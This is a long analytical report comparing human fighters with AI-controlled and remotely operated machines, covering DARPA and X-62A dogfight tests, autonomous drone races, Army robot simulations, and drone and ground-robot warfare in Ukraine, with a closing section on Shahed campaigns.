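DARPA's Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron declined to give the score because it was classified, so the winner is not publicly known. He did say that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in earlier simulations, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before the real flights. It is unclear how much of the AI's advantage survived that change, and Hefron acknowledged that gaps remained between simulated and real tests.

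Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, described a later flight that she watched for the Associated Press. She wrote that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air, but she gave no score either. The Air Force controlled access to the flights and was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft. Her report is some evidence that the AI could win, but it is much weaker than a published record of wins and losses.

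Tests in 2026 addressed the problem of perfect information. In April, the X-62A used live data from an onboard infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, Kohler reported for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights.

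This claim comes from Lockheed Martin, which made the sensor and helped develop the AI. The company does not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away. An intercept here means reaching a good tactical position, which is easier than winning a fight. Even so, the test removes part of the objection to the 2020 result, because the software had to work with what a real sensor could detect.

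In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying F-16s from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. In the next tests, several aircraft will fight too far apart for their pilots to see each other. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of modern warfare.

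### Drone races

Racing pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones using a headset, much as pilots of explosive drones do in Ukraine. If software could fly the explosive drones instead, defenders would have no pilot or radio link to attack.

#### Swift

Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first program to compete with champion drone racers on equal terms. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its races against three champions on an indoor track with seven gates. Each race was three laps of 75 metres. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and each human pilot had a week to practise.

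Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, for a total of 15 out of 25, or 60%. If the program and the humans were equally good, the program would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the head-to-head results alone do not show that Swift was better. Its speed is stronger evidence, because its best race was half a second faster than any human's best.

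Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had a sensor that measured the drone's acceleration, which the pilots could not feel from the ground. But the pilots' cameras captured four times as many frames a second as Swift's. Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

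Swift used only its onboard sensors during races, but its developers had prepared it with data from a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that measures a drone's position very accurately. An attacker would not have such a system on an enemy's battlefield, and its absence can affect performance. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that an autonomous drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with instruments, but was only "competitive" against a champion in one without them.

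#### Abu Dhabi

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such help altogether. The organisers built the drones, gave each a single forward-facing camera and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Human and AI entrants then raced in a knockout tournament over two laps of an 11-gate course. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in a row.

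The Delft drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, but its human opponents have no recorded times in those heats. Neither side has a recorded time in the final, although the European Space Agency, which had helped develop the control software, says the drone crossed the line first (ESA, 2025). The drone therefore never won a heat against a champion with a recorded finish. It still seems likely that it would have beaten them anyway, because the fastest time listed for any of the three champions in the tournament was 19.71 seconds.

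Other AI teams did less well. Human pilots knocked out two of them in the quarter-finals with slow times of 23 and 24 seconds, because the AI drones recorded no time.

A human pilot won the next championship, in January 2026. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes a best-of-nine final between the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. TII had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.03 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). In the early heats, Kim often let the AI drone lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash. The final was tied at four wins each when the AI drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

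Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the ability to recover made the difference. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported the same weakness in Swift, which they never trained to keep flying after a crash. A human pilot can continue after hitting a gate if the drone still works.

#### A rematch in Zurich

The Zurich group's latest program looks much stronger against a single opponent. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained it in simulation against a variety of other racing programs so that it would learn to block, overtake and give way. They then raced it against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion.

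In five one-on-one races, the program finished every time, while Schaepper covered only 53% of the distance on average before crashing. In four more races he faced three AI drones at once, and at least one always finished ahead of him. His best result was second place, after two of the AI drones collided. Geles and colleagues noticed that he took greater risks when he was behind, and often hit a gate or lost control as a result. Flying alone, he was only about a second slower than the program over three laps and never crashed.

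This may be the best result for AI so far, but conditions were easier for the program than in Abu Dhabi. The program got its own position from a motion-capture system and also received every competitor's relative position and speed, while Schaepper had only his headset. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the new program, called comparisons that rely on motion capture unfair to human pilots.

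AI drones that rely only on their own cameras still fly badly near other drones. Delft's drone could not detect other drones, and in a separate race between four AI drones in 2025 it flew into one of them. When four AI drones raced together at the 2026 event, two clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and one finished. Even in Geles and colleagues' simulations, where every drone knew where the others were, drones completed an average of about 90% of the race when four flew together but 56% when eight did. A cheap swarm may therefore lose some drones to collisions when flying through a narrow space, although drones attacking in the open have more room.

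#### Why crashes matter less to an attacker

A crash matters more in a race than in war. Delft's team trained several versions of its program and found that the faster ones were less reliable. One of the slowest completed 88% of its 43 flights, while the version that won the time trial completed five out of seven (71%).

Two crashes in seven flights is a serious problem for a racing team, but an attacker whose drones explode on arrival anyway may accept that rate. If each drone has a five-in-seven chance of reaching the target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three reaches it is about 98%. In Geles and colleagues' simulated races, programs trained only for speed failed to finish most of their races but still won more often than any other kind, which is roughly the trade-off that the owner of a one-way weapon wants.

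It is harder to tell whether the skill carries over to targets other than gates. Both Swift and the Delft drone had a map of the track. The Delft drone works out its position from the corners of square gates of known size, and Bahnam and colleagues admit that people adapt to other shapes far more easily. A truck under trees has no such corners, and its driver can move it.

The part of the Delft program that flies the drone is a neural network with only three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It runs on an ordinary flight controller, so it could make each drone more effective without raising its price much. The camera processing needs a more powerful computer, which the Delft drone also carried.

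### Fooling the machines

People have also beaten machines by moving or disguising themselves in ways the machines' training did not cover. Paul Scharre recounts how eight US Marines sneaked up on a detection system that DARPA had trained to recognise people, and it detected none of them. Two hid under a cardboard box, two somersaulted and one disguised himself with fir branches.

This test is limited evidence of how people would fare against robotic forces. The system had learned from people walking around normally, so the Marines needed only to behave differently to evade it. Its developers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data the following week. The Marines also knew they were facing a machine and had time to experiment, while a soldier who guesses wrong about a drone's software may not get a second attempt.

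More varied training helps. Bahnam and colleagues trained their gate detector mostly on artificial images with randomly varied backgrounds, lighting, colours and viewing angles. Their drone completed the course even when half of its camera images were corrupted, partly because it combined the remaining images with data from other sensors and a model of its own flight, so fooling the camera for a moment was not enough to stop it.

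Racing drones may still struggle in conditions unlike those they were trained on. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues warned that Swift could fail if the track looked different from the one in training. Three years later, Al Shehhi said that unfamiliar lighting could still affect her team's drone, and that a team sometimes discovers such problems only after a real flight. This is only indirect evidence about military systems, which detect people and vehicles rather than gates and have better sensors and more data. It suggests that newer systems resist the disguises their developers have thought of but may still fail against others. A defender could gain surprise with a new disguise but probably could not rely on it for long.

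### Exercises with larger forces

A duel between two pilots leaves out most of what an army does. In 2019, the US Army used a computer simulation at Fort Benning, Georgia, to test what robots would add to an infantry platoon. According to Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019), Captain Philip Belanger commanded a platoon with drones and ground robots in nearly a dozen simulated battles. The platoon repeatedly routed defenders who outnumbered it three to one, and it lost no human soldiers.

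The platoon had 40 soldiers and the defending company about 120. Commanders would normally give such an attack to a battalion of more than 600, according to a summary of the report in Asia Times (2019). The soldiers controlled the robots through what ExecutiveGov's *Army Reinforces Troops With Drones, AI in Simulated Battle* calls a "platoon artificial intelligence cloud". The losing side in the simulation was conventional infantry, so the exercise is directly relevant to how people with ordinary weapons might fare against an enemy's robots.

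The Army estimated that the robots had increased the platoon's combat power about tenfold. This is close to the result from Lanchester's square law, under which a force outnumbered three to one has to be more than nine times as effective to win. But the similarity is only weak confirmation, because the robots also added units to the platoon's side.

A better reason for caution about the tenfold figure is that it matched the Army's target, in a test that an office responsible for robots helped run. The Army had named the experiment "10x" because it wanted platoons to become ten times as effective and to decide ten times as fast, according to Inside Defense. It took some of the robots from industry proposals. The U.S. Army's *The 10x Tank Platoon* lists the Army's Robotics Requirements Division among the organisers and describes the simulation as the most important in their history.

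A simulation can be run honestly and still assume that radios work, robots do not get stuck in ditches, and one soldier can direct several robots under fire. If one of those assumptions fails, the defenders may have a much better chance. If mud and jamming disabled half of a platoon's robots, its 40 people would be attacking a company with only the other half.

In April 2026, a brigade of the Army's 101st Airborne Division sent real uncrewed ground and air vehicles ahead of its soldiers to break through mock enemy defences at Fort Polk in Louisiana. Its commander told Breaking Defense (2026) that the breach is the most dangerous point in a battle for an infantry battalion. Robots should help most in this kind of task, since somebody has to go first and the enemy knows roughly where to aim. But broken ground and obstacles, which a simulation can easily leave out, are also most likely to stop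 a machine there.

Press accounts of NATO's Hedgehog 2025 exercise in Estonia reported that a small drone team playing the enemy had disabled much larger units. The soldiers and vehicles were real but the explosions were simulated, so umpires had to decide which drone flights counted as hits and what each hit destroyed. For example, 30 hits on armoured vehicles destroy 30 vehicles if every hit counts as a kill, but ten at most if a vehicle usually survives the first two hits. The exercise is better evidence that drones could find and reach the vehicles than of how many they would have destroyed in a war.

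### Endurance and adaptation

All the contests with a published score were short. A simulated dogfight lasted five minutes at most, and the Delft drone's winning runs took about 17 seconds. None of the contests tested pilots flying a second night without sleep, which would favour the machine, or machines operating for a month without spare parts, which might favour the pilot.

The autonomous drones in the races still depended on people on the ground. When the camera on the Delft drone shifted slightly after impacts and repairs, the team flew the course with one of its safer programs and used the recorded images to correct the alignment. Replacing the pilot with software made the drone harder to jam, but somebody still had to repair it, and a defender could attack that person or the workshop.

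People adapted during the contests. Banger survived longer in each successive fight as he tried to work out how the program flew. Kim found a way to race against a faster opponent. Swift, by contrast, had no information about its opponent's position and flew with the same level of risk whether it was ahead or behind.

Machines adapted mostly because their developers changed them. The Delft team adjusted its program between runs in the final tournament, and the X-62A's engineers could load new software from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. Developers can make such changes very quickly and copy an improvement from one machine to every other machine of the same type, while a pilot who learns a trick has to teach it to each colleague.

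In a war lasting months, both sides would go through many such rounds while replacing their losses. None of these contests lasted long enough to show which side would do that better.

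## Soldiers, drones and ground robots in the Ukraine land war

Both sides in the Ukraine war have had more than four years to lose machines, replace them and learn from the enemy, whereas the races and dogfights were over within minutes. People direct the robots on both sides, and most soldiers who face them have their own drones, so the war is better evidence about forces that mix people and machines than about infantry without machines.

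### How drones made the front deadly

Early in the invasion, Ukrainian soldiers flew cheap commercial drones to look for the enemy, and soon adapted them to carry explosives. Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that by late 2023 drones had made driving vehicles near the front extremely dangerous. A tank platoon commander interviewed for Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) remembers pitched battles between tanks, but thinks they are all but impossible now.

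The first change drones brought was constant observation. Each side can now watch much of the ground near the front, so a column of vehicles has little chance of arriving unnoticed. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) reports the Russian analyst Pukhov's view that on some stretches anything visible is attacked immediately. He thinks commanders can no longer mass troops and equipment at the front or within 10 to 15 km behind it.

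Observation matters more because FPV drones, unlike expensive missiles, are cheap enough to use against a single soldier, although most of them miss. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small FPV drones succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30–50%. One reason is that the signal can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck going 50 km/h travels about 28 to 42 metres.

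Drone crews make up for a low hit rate by sending more drones. If each drone has a one-in-eight chance of hitting its target, independently of the others, eight drones have a 66% chance of at least one hit. A soldier could escape several attacks and still be unlikely to survive the week.

Fibre-optic control lets drones avoid the jamming used against radio-controlled ones. The drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, and the pilot's commands travel through the cable instead of by radio. Wiggins (2026) reports that Russian technicians fill the hollow core of the cable spool with explosives, although the windings weaken the fragmentation, while Ukrainian engineers use the space for electronics. According to Kirichenko, Russia's fibre-optic drones have extended the danger zone deep behind the Ukrainian front, where they threaten supply routes.

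#### Spreading out

Infantry responded to drones by hiding and spreading out. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front, or roughly one person every 400 to 800 metres. Ukraine's lines would be thin even without drones, because front-line units often have just 50–60% of their authorised strength.

Russian attackers spread out too, replacing mass assaults with infiltration by small groups. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia occupied 31–34% more territory in 2025 than in 2024, while its estimated casualties fell from 430,000 to 418,000. On these figures, Russia suffered about a quarter fewer casualties per square kilometre occupied than the year before.

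However, dispersal also creates risks. Small Wars Journal points out that a company under drone attack can put up a great deal of fire and protect itself with jammers, while a team of six isolated 400 metres from the nearest friendly soldiers can do very little. Such a team may also spend hours moving forward, which gives drones more time to find it. Russian advances had largely stalled by 2026, which the Kyiv Independent (2026) attributes partly to Ukrainian forces learning to counter infiltration.

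*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article that applies Lanchester's laws to cheap drones, argues that an army needs numbers to take or defend an objective, but that massing troops on a battlefield full of drones gets them killed. It calls this dilemma the "mass effect". Troops have to disperse, come together quickly for the attack and disperse again. Under the square law, the side that brings more fighters into contact still has the advantage, but drones can now attack those fighters while they are gathering.

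### The share of casualties caused by drones

Most recent estimates attribute 70–80% of casualties to drones. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, gives this range for the killed and injured on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). In the Kyiv Independent (2026), Oleksiy Melnyk of Kyiv's Razumkov Center gives the same range for Russian casualties. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties.

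Some estimates fall well outside this range. Euromaidan Press (2026) attributes up to 90% of Russian casualties to FPV drones alone. Ukrainian military officials cited in Digi24's *Dronele ucrainene ucid acum soldații ruși* (2026) attribute only a quarter to a half of Russia's losses of people and equipment to drones. Yet the same article reports that Ukrainian drone units killed or seriously wounded more than 33,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025, which would be 94% of the month's roughly 35,050 Russian casualties from all causes.

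Both extremes are hard to believe. Drone crews film their hits, but often nobody films a soldier stepping on a mine, so counts based on video may overstate the share of casualties caused by drones. Two crews might also claim the same casualty. When a drone finds a soldier and a shell then kills him, it is unclear which weapon the death should be attributed to. All these figures also come from Ukraine or countries that support it.

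The change over time is clearer than the exact share. In August 2023, some people believed that artillery caused 80–90% of Ukrainian casualties, as the political scientist Stephen Biddle noted in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023).

### Assaults with ground robots

#### Lyptsi, December 2024

Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators steered the robots remotely throughout. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those still working afterward drove back behind Ukrainian positions. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation and reports that it destroyed the Russian positions.

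*Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) calls Lyptsi a prominent early experiment. This seems about right, since the surviving robots withdrew instead of occupying the ground.

#### Surrender to robots, summer 2025

In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russians had surrendered and no Ukrainian had been hurt, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the ground-robot unit NC13 in Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade, told CNN about what appears to be the same operation and dated it to the previous summer. *'Robots don't bleed'*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, describes two Russian soldiers with their hands up, obeying machines that a pilot controlled from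 miles away.

Zinkevych claimed that this was the first time robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová and colleagues say his claim is hard to corroborate. Even if it is true, the prisoners surrendered to an army that could accept their surrender, and a person was watching through the camera. Their surrender is therefore weak evidence about how soldiers would respond to machines that nobody was directing.

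#### Forty-five days in one position

Late in 2025, the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, claimed that a single ground robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Zinkevych said that only the robot was there. According to Kirichenko, it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. So even if no soldiers were stationed at the position, people still had to supply and repair the robot.

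Evidence for this comes from the army that used the robot. The result is also less impressive if the Russians attacked rarely or weakly. A machine gun that covers one approach for six weeks is useful, but it cannot search a cellar or guard prisoners.

#### Operation Vivaldi, 2026

Ukraine's best example of robots in an offensive is Operation Vivaldi, which the Third Army Corps carried out north of Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Axe (2026) dates its start to March. On 14 October, the corps announced that the fourth and final stage was over. Its commander, Andriy Biletsky, claimed that the operation had retaken 277 square kilometres, about the area of a square 17 km on each side.

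Some robots cleared mines ahead of the troops. According to *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*, they cleared 30 km of routes, finishing an especially difficult section in two nights, and no engineers were hurt. The corps estimated that two companies of engineers would have needed a week for the same work, and that robots were removing about 60% of the anti-personnel mines in its area.

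Crossing open ground is often the most dangerous part of a ground robot's mission, so the corps used heavy bomber drones to drop some explosive robots about 10 km behind Russian lines, according to RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026). In July, another brigade had used an uncrewed boat to deliver an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea. During Vivaldi, operators also fired grenade launchers from robots and then blew up the robots inside Russian fortifications.

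People and conventional weapons played a large part in Vivaldi. Artillery and drones attacked command posts and river crossings, while air defence and electronic warfare units kept Russian drones from seeing the preparations. Infantry then advanced behind the machines. A corps spokesperson said in *For first time, Ukrainian forces have conducted ground assault behind enemy lines* that infantry win wars, but the corps sends robots in first to protect them. Vivaldi is therefore decent evidence that robots can help an attack succeed, although it is impossible to say how much ground the corps would have retaken without them.

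#### The 28-robot assault, October 2026

A much larger attack seems to have failed about two weeks after Vivaldi ended. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) gives the make-up of the force according to a Russian military channel:

- 18 robots each carried a pair of single-shot AT4 grenade launchers.
- 2 robots carried Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers.
- 8 robots carried explosives for their operators to detonate.

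The first 18 robots could therefore fire only 36 shots between them. Russian sources claim that their reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones stopped the attack by dropping munitions on the robots or by carrying explosives into them.

Accounts disagree about where and when this happened. A Ukrainian website that used Russian material dates it to 28 October, while Axe puts it on or shortly before 30 October. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of analysts, places it in the Lyman sector because the footage mentions a Russian division. Axe places it near the village of Druzheliubivka, which he says is in northern Kharkiv region. By 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not publicly confirmed the attack.

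Axe nevertheless calls it the largest confirmed attack by ground robots in the war. Defence24 treats both the number of robots and the outcome as unconfirmed. The Russian footage shows selected drone strikes, and Axe could not tell from it whether any robot got close enough to attack.

Axe thinks the next 28 robots may succeed because Ukraine can make many more. Whether they do depends partly on how many drones the Russian defence used. If each FPV drone had a 10–15% chance of destroying a robot, stopping all 28 would take roughly 190 to 280 drones. At a success rate of 70–80%, it would take 35 to 40. Russia would find it hard to use the larger number every day along a long front, but it might be able to keep using the smaller one.

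A simpler explanation for the different outcomes of the two operations is control of the air just above the ground. During Vivaldi, the corps first tried to blind Russian drones. The 28 robots attacked in daylight, and the Russians apparently saw them from far away. If the Russian account is correct, the robots lost to other remotely operated machines rather than to soldiers with rifles.

### What ground robots usually do

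Assaults are a small part of what ground robots do. In the Third Assault Brigade, about 95% of ground-robot tasks involve logistics or evacuation and only 2% involve combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. The Khartiia unit, which carried out Ukraine's first fully robotic operation, also reports that logistics is still its robots' most important role.

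This work is needed because the infantry is dispersed. Scattered positions need more batteries, jammers and building materials, but trucks cannot reach them safely. Soldiers used to carry much of these supplies over the last few kilometres, and some have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave a position.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted about 2,900 ground robot missions in November 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026). The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 20 August. Flying drones still do far more. *More than 33,000 occupiers were neutralised by Armed Forces’ USF units* (2026) reports that Ukraine's ground robots carried out almost 2,100 tasks in December 2025, while its aerial drones carried out about 339,000, roughly 160 times as many.

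Ground robots also often break down or get destroyed. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on their way to him, before a seventh completed a 64 km mission and brought him back alive. On another rescue, near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot travelled about 12 km each way in 12 hours. An FPV drone hit it and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but the wounded soldier survived.

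Bidochko considers losing six robots justifiable when the alternative is repeatedly sending people along the same route. That is surely right for a rescue, but an attacker who loses six robots for every one that gets through may not have enough left to exploit the success.

### How many Russian robots Ukraine has hit

Russia also uses ground robots, and Ukraine has published two inconsistent totals for Russian losses. The Defence Ministry counted 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled by drones between January and late November 2026. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) reports that crews recorded every hit on video in DELTA, a Ukrainian battlefield information system, and that specialists at Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, checked the recordings. But Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*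 (2026) reports that the General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November.

So the count for less than one year is 860 higher than the count for the whole war. This may be because the ministry includes disabled robots and the General Staff does not. Russian crews may also repair disabled robots, which Ukrainian drones can then hit again. In either case, 4,073 would overstate the number of robots Russia has permanently lost.

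The ministry's monthly figures are more informative. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) gives 460 hits in January, 215 in March, 511 in August and 466 in October. Hits may have increased after spring because Ukrainian drones were getting better at stopping robots or because Russia was using more of them. A loss rate can't be calculated without knowing how many robots Russia sent out.

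### How people stop the machines

Some counters break the connection between a machine and its operator, and their success depends on the type of connection.

| How the operator controls the machine | What can break the connection | What limits this counter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Jamming, or hills and buildings in the way | Relays can carry the signal around obstacles |
| Mesh network, in which machines pass on one another's signals | Jamming | The signal may find another route |
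| Satellite | Jamming, or restrictions by the provider | The provider has to cooperate |
| Fibre-optic cable | Trees and stones that snag and break the cable | Radio jamming has no effect |
| Software on the final approach | Losing sight of the target | Radio jamming near the target has little effect |

Russian jammers often protect a circle of about 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, according to CSIS. More powerful equipment can disrupt signals over a much larger area. But Colonel Vadym Sukharevsky, when he commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, complained that Ukrainian jamming often interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

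Developers have adapted to jamming. The American company Skydio first sent Ukraine a drone that used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming caused communication failures. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a more resistant model. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, expects the contest to continue and says advances in jamming, air defence and deception are matching improvements in autonomy.

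Satellite control also gives the company that runs the satellites power over the outcome. In February 2026, according to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the Starlink satellite service on long-range drones. Axe points out that Ukraine's robots depend on the same company's decisions. Ukrainian crews therefore often fit a ground robot with several control systems. A jammer might still defeat two radio links at once, so a cable probably adds more security than a second radio.

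Physical counters work against every control link, at least in principle:

- **Mines** can destroy ground robots however their operators control them. They do nothing to a drone that stays in the air.
- **Nets** over roads and trenches can catch a drone's propellers or set off its charge before it reaches anyone. They protect only the places they cover, and a ground robot may be heavy enough to drive through them.
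- **Small arms** can destroy ground robots and sometimes drones, but the soldier has to be close, which exposes him to other drones.
- **Other drones** can find and attack ground robots from a safe distance. The ministry attributes all 4,073 of its recorded hits to them.

A final counter is to attack the people who run the machines. General Oleksandr Syrsky, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, ordered special units to find and destroy Russian drone crews and their command posts. These targets are plentiful, because an uncrewed force can need more people than many countries have in their whole army. *More than 33,000 occupiers were neutralised by Armed Forces’ USF units* cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia's uncrewed forces already had 80,000 personnel and planned to have 165,500 in 2026.

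Attacking the operators works whatever control link they use, provided the attacker can find them. Satellite links let operators stay much farther away. A fibre-optic cable keeps them closer, but a pilot who sends no radio commands is probably harder to find.

### How much the software does

CSIS concluded that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield was yet autonomous, in the sense of pursuing a goal by itself in unpredictable conditions. Software handled parts of a mission, such as navigation and recognising targets, but people decided whether to attack. That analysis uses procurement figures from 2024, so the situation may well have changed. The 2026 CSIS paper described earlier makes stronger, though inconsistent, claims about Russian systems.

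The most useful function is last-mile navigation. A pilot flies the drone towards the target area, finds a target on the video feed and locks on to it. A small onboard computer then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. If the pilot locks on from 1 km away and jamming extends 300 metres around the target, the drone flies itself for about 700 metres before it reaches the jammed area.

According to CSIS, this raises the success rate from around 10–20% to 70–80% and lets crews use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but its ranges are consistent with anything from 3.5 to eight times. These figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some interviewees sell the technology. Crews may also use the better drones against easier targets.

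A drone guided by target-recognition software will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point, so it may disable the tank without destroying it. Developers also have to keep retraining the software to deal with new camouflage and decoys.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. If most FPV drones had AI software, localised jamming would be much less useful than it was then. Attacks on operators might also achieve less, because an army could replace lost operators quickly. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day.

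Ground robots have progressed more slowly. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation for them, and that drone swarms were still limited to small experiments. Zinkevych, whose unit specialises in armed ground robots, doubts that fully autonomous weapons belong on the battlefield. He told Kottasová and colleagues that people must always make the final decision, because an AI might malfunction or mistake a friend for an enemy.

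### Whether drones have transformed land war

Zagorodnyuk argues that Ukraine is seeing a revolution in military affairs, meaning that new technology changes how armies fight and forces them to reorganise. Old methods stop producing the expected results in such a revolution, and he thinks this is happening to armies that rely on concentrating troops or on air superiority. An army may keep enemy jets away and still fail to stop small drones flying a few hundred metres above the ground.

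Zagorodnyuk also argues that drones are more than a substitute for weapons Ukraine cannot afford. Western armies spent decades buying small numbers of expensive, accurate weapons. Cheap drones now provide accurate weapons in large numbers, and he expects them to trouble rich armies as well. He accepts that Ukraine still needs artillery and armour. Ryan makes a similar case about ground robots, calling their use in Ukraine the first generation of "Robotic Ground Combat".

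Biddle took the opposite view in Military Times in 2023. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, he wrote, but Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 alone, and few people concluded that tanks were obsolete. He also calculated that Ukraine's artillery and drones caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 shells, compared with three for artillery in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as continuing a long trend, because soldiers protect themselves from new weapons by dispersing, taking cover and hiding.

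His figures are from before drones became the main cause of casualties, so they cannot settle the argument now. Low tank losses could also mean that an army is afraid to use its tanks. But soldiers did adapt by dispersing and hiding, as he predicted, and Russia's infiltration tactics worked for a time in 2025.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, describe air warfare as a competition between hiders and finders, in which each side tries to detect the enemy while staying out of sight. New sensors and weapons lead to new countermeasures. They tested this on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed skilled people and expensive support. They expected close combat to continue because ground forces could still hide.

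Their evidence concerned drones weighing more than 600 kg, which fly at medium altitude and are much easier to detect than an FPV drone. Some of their conclusions, particularly the need for expensive support, may not apply to smaller drones. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, nevertheless applies the same idea to Ukraine. It argues that Ukraine's drones have not given it a decisive strategic advantage, partly because Russia built up its own drone arsenal.

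People on both sides of this debate agree that soldiers whom the enemy can see are in great danger, and that both armies keep finding countermeasures. They disagree mainly about whether such different tools and tactics in an old contest amount to a revolution. The answer makes little difference to a soldier with no drones or jammers, since the enemy can find him from kilometres away and he has few ways to strike back.

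Sources disagree about who can win ground. The Latvian intelligence service thinks drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side, while RealClearDefense describes Vivaldi as a sign that robots might eventually restore movement to the battlefield. This is plausible if the robots can reach enemy positions without attracting drones, which is the purpose of carrying them over the front.

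Robots find it harder to hold ground after taking it. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Valerii Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks the technology cannot yet replace people on a large scale. Kirichenko points out that when small Russian groups slip into a town, soldiers still have to clear the buildings and stay there.

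## Cheap attack drones against expensive air defences

Both armies at the front in Ukraine rely heavily on cheap weapons, so their experience is weak evidence of what a large budget can do. Three campaigns of long-range attack are more direct evidence, because the defenders were rich or had rich allies. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Russia sends drones and missiles in mass raids against Ukrainian cities and power stations. Iran attacked Gulf states, Israel and US forces after the United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February 2026.

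The best-known drone in these campaigns is the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia and the United States have both copied. People choose its target and decide when to launch it, so all three campaigns concern robots as tools. After launch, a typical Shahed follows a programmed route without a pilot. The defender has no drone crew nearby to shell and often no control link to jam, although interfering with satellite navigation can still send the drone off course. In these respects, a Shahed is closer to an autonomous machine than an FPV drone is.

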